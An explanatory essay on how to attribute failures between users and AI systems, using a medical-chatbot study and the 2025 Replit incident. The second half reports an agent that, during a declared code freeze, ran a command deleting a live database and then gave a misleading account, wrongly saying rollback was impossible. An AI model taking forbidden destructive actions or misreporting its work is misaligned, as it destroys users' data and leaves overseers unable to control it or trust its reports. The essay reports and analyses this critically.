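A chatbot that does well when researchers test it alone can still do badly when ordinary people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about an invented patient, then had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used any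 source they liked, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could name a relevant condition in nearly every case, so most of the failure on that measure must have come from the exchange between person and model.

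In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations. So about 30 points of the drop occurred before a relevant condition appeared on the screen, and about another 30 occurred afterwards, when people read the reply and chose their answer.

Some of the loss before that point came from what people left out. One participant, whose invented patient had gallstones, described bad stomach pains after a takeaway but not exactly where the pain was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. By the tests used here, the failure may well have depended on the omission, and giving the model the fuller description would show whether it did. But someone without medical training can't be expected to know that the location matters, and a doctor would have asked about it. It seems fairer to describe the failure as "the model suggested a cause without asking where the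 pain was", which treats the weakness as the system's and the short message as its trigger.

Small differences in wording also affected the chatbot's advice. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The difference cannot be blamed on carelessness by the first participant.

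Errors that follow a correct reply are harder to attribute to the system or the person. If the model listed three conditions, including the right one, and the person picked another, the person made the last mistake, but the model hadn't made clear which condition was most likely or most urgent. Changing the reply while keeping the reader the same would test whether the reply contributed to the mistake, but this requires real readers. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the results did not predict how people had done. This is a reason to be cautious about using simulated users to replay conversations like Adam Raine's.

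The three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining someone else's symptoms rather than feeling their own. The study's design is still the right one for an investigator to copy, because it tested the models both alone and with people. Testing the models alone would have found almost nothing wrong with their ability to name conditions, while testing them only with people would have made them seem to lack that knowledge.

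### The deleted database

Users of software agents can choose what the agent is allowed to access or change. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit that writes and runs code on request. He described the work in public posts as it progressed. On the ninth day, after he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, it ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

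Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The agent had been working on the development version of the app, but it could also alter the live data. Replit began automatically separating the development version from the live data, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Lemkin had complained that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze, so his instruction not to make changes was only text in the agent's input.

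An investigator could define the failure as "the agent issued a command that altered the database after being told to change nothing". The table gives a best guess at what each choice affected.

| Choice | Made by | Would a different choice have stopped the agent issuing the command? | Would it have protected the live data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an agent on a project with real data | Lemkin | Probably not | Yes |
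| Letting the agent alter the live database | Replit, by default | Probably not | Yes |
| Relying on a written instruction for the freeze | Replit, which offered no lock | Probably not | Yes |

Lemkin's decision to trust an agent with real records therefore shows strong outcome dependence and little sign of failure dependence. If the database had held invented records, the agent would probably have run the same command, and he would have lost nothing of value. Ezell and colleagues list "excessive tool access", meaning more access than the task needs, among the contextual factors in agent incidents. The label fits here, but a reader could wrongly think the user had granted the access, when it was how the product worked.

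His conduct could have affected the agent in other ways. He had been arguing with it for days, sometimes in capital letters, and the long history may have made it less reliable, which OpenAI says can happen with ChatGPT. Replit could have tested this by restoring a copy of the project from just before the deletion and running the agent a few hundred times, first with the full history and then with only a single calm instruction to change nothing. If the agent broke the freeze equally often in both cases, his manner made no difference. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the "probably not" entries in the table rest on judgement.

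The agent's own account can't take its place. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing what looked like an empty database. A language model produces such a sentence because it resembles what a person would write after a similar mistake, so the sentence is poor evidence of what led to the command.

Lemkin had explicitly forbidden what the agent did. No user in Carro and Lagnado's stories about a hacked bank went that far. When the user in the story asked only for money, participants thought the losses much more likely to have happened anyway without the user (41 out of 100) than without the AI (19). People seem to regard someone who only sets a goal as easy to replace. They would probably excuse Lemkin even more readily, and the causal evidence in this incident also supports excusing him.

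The agent then made a separate mistake when it told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling the project back to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and it worked. Masad said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. That was a gap in the information Replit had given it, and Lemkin's conduct didn't cause it. If he had believed the agent and started again from nothing, the permanent loss would have depended on his trust in it, but the agent would have made the false statement whether he trusted it or not.
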